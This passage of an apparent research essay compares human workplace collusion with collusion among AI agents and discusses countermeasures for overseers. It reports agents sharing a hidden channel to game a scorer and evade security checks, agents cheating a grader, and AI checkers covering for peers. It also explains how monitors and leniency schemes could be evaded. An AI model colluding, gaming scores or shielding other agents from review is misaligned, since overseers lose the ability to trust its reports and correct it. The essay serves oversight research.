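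It is also unclear how much the agents influenced one another to misbehave. In their written reasoning, some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. But an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway. This selection could also explain why there was no sign of an agent trying to report the others. Among DeepMind's 100 agents, which could come across the false proofs while doing honest work, 24 objected.

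OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it had trained models to work as subordinates of another agent, which may have made them too willing to go along with requests from their peers. Anderson notes that this would be less worrying than if the models had learned to team up as a general way of getting things done. The case at the UK institute weakens OpenAI's explanation because it involved a model from another company, Anthropic, though Anthropic may train its models in a similar way.

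The posts on the public website come closest to collusion against an overseer. An agent that submits another agent's answer appears to have done work it has not done, much as a warehouse worker appears busy when a friend scans an item. This is a form of mutual cover, and the company that ran the agents did not want it. But the agents were helping one another with their current task. Nothing in the accounts of the three incidents points to an agreement to deceive the overseers that lasted from one task to the next.

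In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI once removed the agents' channel without noticing it, and agents later set it up again. This could suggest a more durable, shared practice if the later agents were following something the earlier ones had left for them. But they may instead have faced the same obstacle and found the same way around it independently, just as 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same name without consulting anyone.

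## Which human tactics and conditions carry over to AI agents

The agents in the Hugging Face attack probably thought of setting up a second message channel independently of one another. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators, reading the agents' messages and reasoning. According to OpenAI, a software change on 6 July erased everything on the old channel. The investigators found that two days later, one agent set up a new place to leave messages without knowing that other agents had started a separate one about five hours earlier. The idea may still have had a common source, because OpenAI has said that its agents had used such channels in training since May.

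The drivers at Reagan National Airport had to find one another, agree on a signal and trust each other to follow it. Copies of one AI model may be able to skip some of these steps, but they also lack pay, friendships and, often, any memory of past favours. The table lists the conditions each tactic depended on among people and whether AI agents meet them.

| Tactic | What it needed among people | Do AI agents meet the condition? |
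|---|---|---|
| Shared know-how | A place to talk, and a supervisor that applied the same rules to everyone | Yes, wherever they can read one another's messages or work |
| Joint action | Enough participants, and a way to discourage free riders | Often, and they may need less discouragement |
| Mutual cover | A signal that someone else could produce, and a partner who returned the favour | Usually the first; the second may not matter |
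| Side deal | A checker with discretion, and a reason to use it in the worker's favour | Discretion, yes; a reason, possibly |

### Shared know-how

Drivers' forums were useful because one app applied the same rules to everybody, so a trick that worked for one driver would probably work for others. AI agents doing similar tasks under one automated supervisor could share tricks for the same reason. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new channel, mostly to share information and ideas.

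The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be completed in the required way. Within hours, the group had a shortcut that would have given the right answer to any task. The agents did not rely on it because they thought an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer. They spent days trying to get past this check, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran one.

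Food couriers also acted on false theories about their apps. A shared channel spreads mistakes as easily as good tips, and copies of one model may be especially poor at correcting them because they are likely to accept the same errors. Another limit, according to Anthropic, is that explaining information takes an AI agent about as much effort as acting on it, while people have time for long meetings before they start work.

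### Joint action

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) summarises what economists have learned about stable collusion. It is easiest when a few parties meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and all stand to gain a lot. It is also easier when newcomers struggle to enter, the group can punish members who break the agreement, and outside supervision is weak. The airport log-off fits these conditions fairly well, except that the drivers in the lot couldn't stop others from switching on their apps outside it.

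OpenAI's agents numbered in the hundreds, newcomers kept arriving, and the group had no obvious way to punish anyone, conditions that would normally be expected to make collusion harder. Yet of the 533 agents active on the channel as the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to free-ride. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help the others.

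These sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because many volunteers had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. Not all the volunteers were eager. Some agents recruited others, and one told a hesitant agent to honour its commitment, much as Donald Roy's workmates reminded him to keep to their ceiling.

The agents' shared interest probably explains why they needed so little enforcement. An airport passenger can ride with only one driver, so drivers compete even while they cooperate. But a discovery about the scorer helped every agent that heard of it, and one agent's use of it took nothing from the others. Automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in learning about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail, but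 the gap between the two counts is wide.

Free riding should therefore remain a problem for AI agents that compete for something scarce, such as customers, but matter much less for agents that face the same obstacle. The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from one incident, in which about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Mutual cover

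A warehouse worker can cover for a friend because the scanner credits each item to whoever logged in. Much of an AI agent's work is text and computer records, which another agent can often produce just as well. On OpenAI's channel, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents were worried enough about impersonation to start adding digital signatures to their messages. The accidental post was not a case of agents covering for each other, but it shows that the name on a record was weak evidence of who had made it.

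Reciprocity is harder to carry over. The warehouse partners took turns, and each could see the same day whether the other had kept the bargain. An AI agent whose run is about to end can't benefit from a returned favour. It may still help, as the agent that founded the channel did when it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time. That agent may have learned in training to hand over unfinished work, in which case its help is weak evidence of how it would treat an agent with a different task.

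The closest example of AI agents covering for each other is still the exchange of answers on a public website, and nobody has shown that those agents kept track of favours.

### Side deals

In Tirole's model, the contractor bribes the supervisor with part of the money the contractor would have lost if the supervisor had reported honestly. Most AI agents have no money to offer, and there seems to be no documented case of one making a deal with the AI system that checks it.

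An AI checker may be lenient without a bargain, however. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on tests of seven leading models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The results suggest that an AI agent that manages others may misjudge their work if it thinks a poor review could lead to their shutdown. If the manager does this on its own initiative, there is no side deal, and an overseer who looked only for messages between the two agents would find nothing. It is similarly unclear whether the health officials in Udaipur had a deal with the nurses or simply accepted their excuses.

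Wijk and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators worried that its summaries were too charitable.

Idowu and colleagues describe a similar failing in human regulators, who can come to think like the industry they supervise after years of contact. Sol was charitable without years of contact, but it also made errors unrelated to sympathy, so its charity may have been poor judgement. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of Sol lying to them, though they were not confident they would have caught one.

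Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility that the checker might report what a person would expect the other agent to have done instead of what it did. Such a checker resembles the raters who answer "harmless" without reading the post. A reward that depends on satisfying someone who can't see the truth is enough to produce this behavior, even without sympathy or a bribe.

### When copies choose alike

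Suppose ten agents each have a 90 per cent chance of joining a forbidden scheme. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If they are so alike that they always make the same choice, the chance is 90 per cent. In the middle row, they all make the same choice half of the time and decide independently the other half.

| How the agents choose | All ten join | At least one refuses |
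|---|---|---|
| Independently | 35% | 65% |
| As one half of the time | 62% | 38% |
| Always as one | 90% | 10% |

An average of nine agents join in every row, so similarity does not make the agents more willing to join. It makes it rarer for some agents to join while others refuse, which hurts an overseer who is relying on one agent to refuse and report the scheme. But similarity can also hurt a scheme that needs only three participants. Ten independent agents will almost certainly supply them, while ten agents that always make the same choice will all stay out 10 per cent of the time.

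Real copies of a model fall somewhere between deciding independently and always making the same choice. Google DeepMind's 100 agents all ran on one model, but of the 38 that noticed the flaw in the grader, 14 exploited it and 24 refused, so they didn't always choose alike. Their decisions weren't independent either, because some agents cheated only after seeing others get away with it. If each agent in a group of ten had a 37 per cent chance of cheating, independent decisions would lead all ten to cheat in about one group in 20,000, while identical decisions would do so in 37 groups in 100.

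Copies of the same AI model can differ because each has seen different messages and tried different things. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because their histories will be more varied and not all of them will run on Anthropic's models.

The OpenAI agents came closer to unanimity, at least in not raising the alarm. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it would do. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting people and none that tried. If each of 1,300 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the others, the chance of no report would have been about two in a million.

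Either each agent's chance of reporting was far below 1 per cent, or something they had in common kept them from reporting. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach a person. DeepMind's whistleblowers, by contrast, believed they had a direct channel to the organisers. The two groups ran on different models in different situations, so comparing them can't show how much the lack of a channel mattered.

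Being alike may also give agents a reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the drivers' game, each driver earns $9.00 if both log off and $6.00 if neither does. If only one logs off, that driver earns $2.17 and the other earns $10.83. Ordinary drivers would need a threat or a promise to log off together.

Hammond and colleagues describe a different line of reasoning, which decision theorists have studied under the names of superrationality and evidential decision theory. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself might conclude that the copy will probably do as it does. If p is the chance that the two make the same choice, the agent can expect

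9p + 2.17(1 − p) from logging off, and

6p + 10.83(1 − p) from staying online.

Logging off is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.74. The agents don't need to exchange messages, have a shared history or expect to meet again. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Similar agents also don't always cooperate, and Anthropic's agents all defected at once.

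Similarity between AI agents also makes collusion harder to prove. Hammond and colleagues note that two AI systems may act alike because of a common cause, such as the process that produced them. Idowu and colleagues consider distinguishing coordination from correlation the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI agents. Two copies of a model may make matching choices without leaving evidence like the meeting minutes that investigators of a human cartel can look for.

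### What agents lack

Many AI agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones. This weakens the threats that sustain a cartel, because a partner that no longer remembers a betrayal can't punish it. Forgetting therefore has the same effect as impatience. In the earlier example of two sellers, collusion could last only if a dollar next period was worth at least 57 cents today. If it is worth 90 cents, but the partner has only an even chance of remembering from one period to the next, the effective value falls to 45 cents and undercutting becomes more profitable than colluding.

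Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop session on preventing collusion among AI systems, similarly says that private channels and persistent identity make collusion easier, and proposes turnover among the agents to make it harder. Turnover does seem to have kept Amazon's warehouse workers apart. But the hidden routines in the Chinese phone factory continued despite turnover, because newcomers learned them from the people beside them. AI agents that remember nothing themselves can learn such routines from a file of notes.

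AI agents also have no wage to protect. A driver's resentment of low fares lasts from day to day, and the driver may have friends at the airport who feel the same. An AI agent's stake in a scheme may end when its task does, so it has less reason to build a partnership that would help it later. It can still have a strong interest in its current score, and the OpenAI case suggests that this interest can sustain cooperation for days if the task runs that long.

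Overseers can put AI agents through exactly the same situation many times, which no employer can do with workers. If a group of agents colludes in one run out of 100, an overseer who repeats the situation 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The economists who monitored nurses in Udaipur could not go back to the first day and try a different rule, whereas those who studied pricing agents could rewind a run.

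However, the 300 runs give the overseer little information about situations it didn't think to test, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Rerunning a group of 1,200 agents for several days also costs much more than rerunning a pricing game between two.

Finally, a company can retrain its agents or replace all of them at once, without notice or negotiation, which makes a lasting conspiracy harder to sustain. But a restarted agent is still the same model, unlike the new person a factory hires after firing a dishonest auditor. Retraining does change the model, though not always as intended. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, but a later Claude model went back to doing it.

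Deterrence is also weaker when agents are easy to replace. Couriers avoided forbidden programs, or at least said they did, because the platform could suspend them. Idowu and colleagues point out that anyone can copy, reset or slightly modify an AI agent with almost no effort, which can wipe out its record of misconduct. Nobody has settled how much a model has to change before it counts as a new one.

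### How far human experience is a guide

Hammond and colleagues recommend drawing on existing efforts to regulate groups of actors in high-stakes settings such as financial markets. They also expect many of the methods people have developed for dealing with someone who knows more than they do to work with AI agents. The best argument for their view is that supervision often failed because of how it worked, not because of who was being supervised. Surge pricing can't distinguish a log-off from a real shortage of drivers, and a scanner can't identify who is holding it. An AI agent in either position would encounter the same gap, whatever its motives.

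Evidence from human workers also shows what happens after an overseer responds. Time clocks raised nurses' attendance until exemptions multiplied, and some truck drivers began to drive less safely once their hours came under electronic control. Most experiments with groups of AI agents end once they find that the agents misbehave, so there is little evidence except from people on how well a remedy works over time.

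One argument against the analogy is that workers colluded for reasons AI agents may not share. The airport drivers were angry about low fares, Roy's workmates feared price cuts, and the fruit pickers held back especially when they worked beside friends. Grievance, material interest and solidarity led these workers to act together. If AI agents have none of these motives, the human cases can't show whether they will collude, let alone how often.

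The analogy could even be dangerous, because human cases could lead an overseer to believe that collusion requires a small group whose members have known each other for a long time and can punish traitors. That overseer would have seen little to fear from 1,200 agents that had never met. Anthropic warns that the assumptions behind successful human coordination may not hold for AI agents, which have "no reputation to lose" and "no colleague who remembers them". It thinks language models have absorbed the content of human norms, but not necessarily the disposition to follow them.

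The evidence from OpenAI answers only part of this objection. Many of those agents had something like a grievance, because they couldn't complete their tasks as instructed. Atlanta's teachers were in a similar position with their targets. The agents also called one another peers, and several gave the good of the group as a reason for risking their own tasks. This language may echo human writing or OpenAI's training in teamwork. It doesn't show that the agents felt solidarity, but they acted on what they said, and that mattered more for the overseer.

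Material interest also carries over, if a score can replace a wage. Long acquaintance and fear of punishment do not, because the agents colluded with very little of either. Human cases are therefore a good guide to where supervision is open to collusion, but an overseer can learn how much it takes to start collusion only by testing the agents.

### Where cooperation ends and collusion begins

A more basic objection is that "collusion" just means cooperation that somebody dislikes. When a checker reports an agent's breach, it cooperates with the overseer at the agent's expense, but nobody calls that collusion. Hammond and colleagues nearly accept this point by defining AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

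Permitted cooperation and collusion can look the same. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software and review one another's findings. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. With one of the models, the group found 266 flaws. OpenAI's agents also had a shared forum, specialists and a common technical problem, but nobody had given them permission to work together or to attack another company.

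The usual definitions distinguish collusion by its secrecy. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents rarely showed any intention of hiding from people. They mainly aimed to fool the automated scorer and get past security checks. A definition that required secrecy from humans would exclude much of what they did.

A better reply is that collusion does depend on someone's point of view, and a definition should specify whose. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines it by harm to other agents or outside parties, as judged by the platform's operator, regardless of whether the agents consider themselves better or worse off. An overseer can therefore apply the term without knowing what an agent wants, or whether it wants anything.

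The reply works only if the overseer has set a boundary between the agents. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, so every message on the channel violated that boundary, including messages from agents that were trying to solve their tasks in the intended way. The channel also helped restrain one agent, which was considering e-mailing a real person to ask for access to data. It consulted the group and dropped the idea after another agent objected on ethical grounds.

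Most companies that use teams of AI agents can't forbid them to talk, because the work depends on it. Idowu and colleagues describe a boundary problem, in which strict monitoring penalises useful teamwork and loose monitoring misses harmful collusion. They add that in new uses of AI, nobody may yet know what normal behaviour looks like. A factory manager who sees one worker clocking out for another knows at once that something is wrong, but an overseer who sees one agent finish another's task may not know whether the agents are covering for each other or helping in the way the company wanted.

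## Measures against collusion and how they would apply to AI agents

Delivery companies also have to tell helpful from harmful cooperation, usually from data alone. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) reports on 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery platforms. The managers said they often discovered a trick by luck, sometimes a week or two late. They sorted what they found into gaming, fraud and industrial action, and treated each differently. Their accounts give the platforms' perspective, but the managers had some reason to make their countermeasures sound successful, and few gave figures.

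### What the platforms did

One platform capped the fee for an order at £45 so that couriers could not keep raising it by refusing. After 15 minutes of refusals, it told the customer that no courier was available. The time limit probably matters more than the cap, because the cap is far above the $7 that the DoorDash campaigners wanted, and the Deliveroo offer described earlier took 90 minutes to rise by about half. Dasgupta and colleagues give no figures for the effect of either rule.

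Uber capped its surge fee at Reagan National Airport, but the short evening surges continued. It also warned that drivers who manipulated fares could face "removal", according to Hypebeast's *Uber & Lyft Drivers Reportedly Rigging App to Create Surge Pricing*. Drivers who kept declining requests faced a milder penalty. Uber told Gizmodo that it might log them out, but that they would not permanently lose their accounts for it. There is no cited evidence that either threat deterred drivers.

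Rewards have a better record against individual conduct. *Exclusionary effects of incentive schemes* (2026) notes that drivers cancel fewer rides when a platform rewards them for not cancelling, though some incentive schemes also discourage drivers from working for a competitor. A driver can cancel a ride alone, so this doesn't show that rewards would stop drivers from logging off together.

In *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, Tripathy models two remedies for collusive log-offs. The first is a freeze period, which locks drivers out of the app after they log off. If the freeze is long enough, colluding drivers lose more by waiting than they gain from the surge, and the platform pays nothing. But the freeze also penalizes drivers who aren't colluding, such as one who logs off to buy petrol.

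The second remedy is a bonus for drivers who stay online. If a driver earns $20 an hour by colluding and $16 from two ordinary trips, a $2 bonus per trip makes up the difference. The platform then pays drivers as much as it did under collusion, so it gains only if passengers spend more in total at ordinary fares than at surge fares. Neither result comes from a trial with real drivers.

In the same model, the platform sometimes profits from the log-off because it takes a share of the higher fares. This can happen when passengers are moderately impatient, so that neither the higher fare nor the longer wait drives too many of them away. Managers described a similar tolerance of fraud. One recalled that in 2015 and 2016 "nobody cared" about it because the business was growing. Another said that staff who fought fraud constantly clashed with the heads of national branches, whose targets rewarded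 growth.

The measure with the clearest result is a two-digit code that the courier has to get from the customer on delivery. One manager said that couriers had falsely marked about 2 per cent of orders as delivered, and that wider use of the code had cut this rate to a tenth. The code works because the customer now has to confirm the delivery. It would not stop a restaurant that poses as the customer, since the restaurant would have the code. It also takes honest couriers some extra time on every delivery.

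Another manager described locking couriers out for a couple of hours after a suspicious transaction, which also put their bonuses at risk. Gaming and fraud reportedly fell a lot, but again there is no figure. Platforms responded to strikes mostly by limiting the damage. When too few couriers were working, software removed restaurants from the app so that customers would not place orders nobody could deliver. One manager said a strike cost "like 13k" and called that "peanuts".

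Dasgupta and colleagues point out that such measures also affect workers who did nothing wrong. A fee ceiling limits everyone's pay, and checks against faked locations also track couriers who never faked one. Workers who find a gap also show the platform what to fix. One manager called this "cat and mouse", with workers responding to each new rule with a new trick.

### What an AI agent has to lose

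Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They propose AI counterparts for each group. Their work is conceptual, so evidence that any of these counterparts work on AI agents has to come from elsewhere.

Sanctions are meant to make collusion unprofitable. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion. In Australia, the former heads of two waste companies received five-year bans from managing corporations. The equivalent sanctions for AI agents are a lower score, the loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion from a system.

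There is some experimental evidence that escalating penalties reduce collusion between AI agents. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested them on pairs of language models that sold two goods. Left alone, such pairs tend to divide the market, each concentrating on one good. An automatic monitor checked public sales data for signs of this and moved offenders from a warning to a fine and then a suspension. Agents could regain good standing, and a log recorded every step. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of 90 runs to 5.6 per cent. A written ban without penalties brought no reliable improvement.

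The agents also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, and these notices may explain part of the effect. The researchers measured collusion by much the same signs the monitor used. Two sellers who cut their output by the same proportion would raise prices without dividing the market, and neither the monitor nor the researchers' measure would have detected this.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, deterring collusion requires the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty to at least equal the gain from colluding. If two sellers each earn 10 per round by colluding and 4 by competing, each gains 6 by colluding. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 24. If the agents get better at hiding collusion and the chance falls to one in ten, the penalty has to rise to at least 60.

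A fine in this experiment was a number subtracted from the profit that the agent's instructions told it to maximise, so it could influence the agent only as long as the agent pursued profit. Deterrence also depends on what an agent believes about detection. One of DeepMind's agents cheated after deciding that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. OpenAI's agents avoided a shortcut because they thought they might be checked, though apparently no check took place.

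Penalties in training work differently because they change the model itself. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues on pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Chica's team penalised a program whenever its price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Most language models in use don't learn from a fine this way, so the next copy starts with the same tendencies.

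Taking away a tool or a communication channel restricts an agent regardless of what it wants. This makes it a safer basis for AI control than a fine, which works only if the agent cares about the penalty. Rewards are harder to choose. A better score has the same weakness as a fine. An overseer could instead offer more freedom to act, but an agent that behaved well only because it expected a check could misuse that freedom.

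### Whom to punish

Investigators of a human cartel can often trace a decision to a person. Idowu and colleagues consider it extraordinarily difficult to trace an AI system's collusion to particular parts of the model or episodes in its training, or to show that an agent meant to coordinate. An overseer can separate the agents to stop the collusion without knowing what caused it or whether they intended it, but retraining them requires knowing what to change. A regulator who fines the company that runs the agents may be punishing it for behaviour it never asked for.

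Sanctions also depend on the offender having a stable identity. Delivery platforms introduced regular facial recognition checks because couriers were renting, swapping or duplicating accounts. AI agents have no equivalent of a face, and Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who changes one per cent of a banned model and releases it under a new name with a clean record. Penalties for the developer would be harder to escape, because a company's money and reputation outlast any version of its product.

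A company that runs all its own agents is in a better position, because it normally decides when to copy or alter them. But if it suspends one agent for colluding, it may still have thousands of copies at work that would collude in the same situation.

### How leniency works

Members of a cartel normally have no reason to confess. Suppose two firms have each gained $10 million by fixing prices, and the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of proving it without help. If they prove it, each firm will be fined $30 million. A firm that keeps quiet can therefore expect to pay $3 million on average, while one that confesses pays $30 million.

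A leniency programme cancels the fine for the first firm to confess and uses that firm's evidence against the other. If both firms rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows one firm's expected fine.

| | The other keeps quiet | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | $3 million | $30 million |
| Confess | $0 | $15 million |

Confessing is cheaper whatever the other firm does, so both confess. Each then expects to pay $15 million, five times what it would expect to pay if both kept quiet. A firm that foresees this will not join the cartel, because the expected fine exceeds the $10 million gain.

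Real cartels also have future profits to protect. If the cartel is worth another $8 million to each firm as long as nobody confesses, a firm that trusts its partner does better by keeping quiet. A firm that expects its partner to confess should still try to confess first, so leniency then works by undermining trust. In research summarised by Competition Policy International, a high fine combined with immunity for the first to report deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of discovering them on their own. Without leniency, participants used low fines to punish partners who broke the agreement, so a mild penalty can help a cartel enforce its own rules.

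Evidence from actual cartels is harder to get because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore used a model which predicts that, if leniency helps, discoveries will rise at first as members confess, then decline as fewer cartels form. Miller applied the model to every American cartel indictment over 20 years. The results were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence, but they do not prove that leniency was the cause, since other changes in enforcement could have affected the numbers.

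Leniency also depends on other ways of finding cartels. In the European Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, 184 of 338 leniency applications came after an investigation had begun. In a note for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) warns against relying too much on leniency and recommends combining it with other detection tools and severe sanctions. Spagnolo and Marvão add in *Cartels and Leniency* that authorities can misuse leniency to collect many convictions while deterring fewer cartels.

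Leniency for AI agents remains a proposal. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first agent to report a scheme and hand over its records should escape any penalty and keep its score, and that agents that report later should receive smaller benefits. An overseer could also use separate agents whose only task is to find collusion, and reward them for each report that turns out to be true.

If agents are rewarded for reporting collusion, one might make false reports about a rival, or two might collude and take turns reporting each other to collect the reward. Checking a report can take more effort than it is worth if the only evidence is the agent's own summary. Agents that gradually came to match each other's prices may also have nothing to confess, because nothing in them represents an agreement.

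Copies of one model pose a further difficulty because leniency depends on distrust between the colluders. Suppose an agent in the cartel example cares about the fine and thinks that, whichever choice it makes, its partner will make the same one with probability p. It expects to pay 3p + 30(1 − p) if it keeps quiet and 15p if it confesses, so keeping quiet is cheaper once p exceeds about 0.71. An agent that accepts this reasoning, which is disputed, would be hard to turn against its copies. Agents built on different models would have less reason to expect the same choice from each other.

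Immunity may not always be necessary. DeepMind's whistleblowers objected to the cheating without being offered a reward, but they had no one to read their complaints, a problem that a better incentive would not have fixed.

### Watching the agents and changing the rules

Authorities that monitor electricity markets and public tenders look for suspicious patterns in prices and bids, then investigate the worst cases. AI agents leave more to examine, including messages, actions and changes to stored notes. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors also replay an episode without the agents' messages to see whether the coordination persists.

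False alarms are a serious problem when collusion is rare. Suppose agents exchange 10,000 messages, 100 of which advance a forbidden scheme. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others raises 585 alarms, 495 of them about useful teamwork. If every alarm brings a penalty, agents learn that it is safer not to help one another at all. Idowu and colleagues therefore propose a graded response, in which a weak signal leads only to closer scrutiny and sanctions require strong evidence.

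*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) looks instead for signs of cartel enforcement, such as punishment for an agent that stops colluding. This avoids treating all similar prices as collusion. But the GPT-4 agents described earlier kept prices high while barely reacting to each other's price cuts, so a test for punishment might not have flagged them.

Market design aims to make collusion difficult before it starts. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing in time to respond. Sometimes a regulator only has to stop companies from signalling to each other, as when the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to. New competitors can also make collusion harder. In France, three mobile phone companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012, and then all three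 launched budget brands.

An overseer could similarly keep AI agents from seeing one another's choices, or tell them only the group's average result after a delay. It could also mix agents built on different models. Idowu and colleagues cite a pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, in which language models colluded less when there were more of them and they were more varied. But agents with a common technical problem may have fewer conflicting interests than those in the pricing experiment.

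Many of these restrictions also make teamwork harder. Agents that can't see one another's work can't correct it, and agents that can't send free-form messages may be unable to report a scheme. Agents that need to react quickly can't wait for delayed results. The freeze period for drivers causes a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it restricts drivers who are taking a break as well as those who are colluding.

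### Keeping the checkers independent

The fifth group, governance, covers the people and procedures behind the other four. Independent monitors sometimes sit in on the evaluation of bids for construction projects, and regulators rotate staff to keep them from growing too close to an industry. Firms may also have to sign a statement that they prepared their bid alone, which exposes them to prosecution if they lied. An AI agent can produce such a statement too, but it does not face prosecution if the statement is false.

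Idowu and colleagues propose that the team that trains agents to perform well should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. The friction between growth and fraud teams at the delivery platforms shows why this matters. They also suggest rotating the AI systems that do the checking, introducing agents in stages, and giving people the power to suspend them immediately. The main obstacle is scale. People can't review millions of interactions a day, but if AI systems do it, somebody has to check those systems too.

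The experiments with auditors in Gujarat and nurses in Udaipur suggest four rules for such checks. The table shows how much progress has been made in applying each rule to AI agents.

| Rule | What it would mean for AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose checkers independently of the checked | Neither the agent nor the team responsible for it selects the checker | Proposed |
| Re-check at random | A second checker or a person repeats some reviews without warning | Proposed |
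| Reward accuracy | The checker's score depends on matching a verified answer | Untested as a safeguard against collusion |
| Log and review exemptions | Every dismissed alarm has a recorded reason, and someone else examines a sample | Untested as a safeguard against collusion |

Random re-checks can work even when they are infrequent. If an overseer repeats one review in five, a checker that covers up ten breaches has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them re-examined. Re-checks help only if the second review is more reliable than the first. Another copy of the same checker might make the same mistake or excuse the same conduct, so the overseer needs to use a different model, a person, or cases whose answers are already known.

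Exemptions are worth counting separately because they can hide a problem, as they did in Udaipur. A falling number of confirmed breaches could mislead an overseer of AI agents if the checker was dismissing more alarms.

### Evasion and the motive to collude

Tighter monitoring can lead people to try harder to evade it or to cause harm in ways it doesn't measure. Scott, Balthrop and Miller measured the second effect among truckers, who kept to their hours more often but drove less safely once electronic logs became compulsory. The nurses' exemptions are closer to evasion. AI agents might adapt in the same way if their training penalises whatever a monitor flags, because they may learn to avoid the signs that trigger the monitor without giving up the conduct behind them.

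That is a good reason to watch for side effects, but not to give up monitoring. The new audit rules in Gujarat prevented most false reports, and the handover code seems to have prevented most false deliveries. In both cases, the agent's own word was no longer accepted as proof. By contrast, the truckers could still make up lost time by speeding, and the nurses could still get an excuse.

An overseer can also try to give agents less reason to collude. Drivers told reporters that they felt forced to manipulate fares after three years of pay cuts, according to Hypebeast. Platform managers likewise saw pay as the main cause of strikes. One described a special team that met protesting couriers to look for common ground, and another said the company was open to talks with unions that wanted to work with it constructively.

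None of this shows how much a complaint channel reduces collusion. The managers gave no figures for strikes before and after such talks, and couriers who are unhappy with their pay can usually complain only through automated forms. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that open strikes may work better for winning dialogue and concessions than covert tricks, which tend to bring tighter rules for everyone. If so, a platform that listens only after a strike gives couriers a reason to hold another. A channel that settled complaints before a strike might avoid this, but it would need the power to change pay or targets.

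A bad target can affect how AI agents behave even if they don't resent it. OpenAI's agents faced many tasks that they probably couldn't complete in the required way, and DeepMind's honest agents permanently lost problems to agents that cheated. An overseer could remove both pressures by giving credit for a well-supported report that a task can't be done, and by reopening problems after a successful complaint.

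Such reports would need checking, because an agent could call any difficult task impossible, just as the nurses claimed field duties that nobody could verify. The overseer would also have to answer complaints quickly, before cheats used up the remaining problems.

Fairer targets would help most with agents that cheat because honest work can't earn them a good score. They would do little about an agent whose aims conflict with the overseer's, and AI control has to allow for such agents. Even then, the overseer would have fewer ordinary breaches to investigate. Nobody seems to have published a comparison, but one would be easy to set up. Researchers could give some groups of agents achievable tasks and a complaint channel that someone answers, give other groups neither, and count how often each group colludes.
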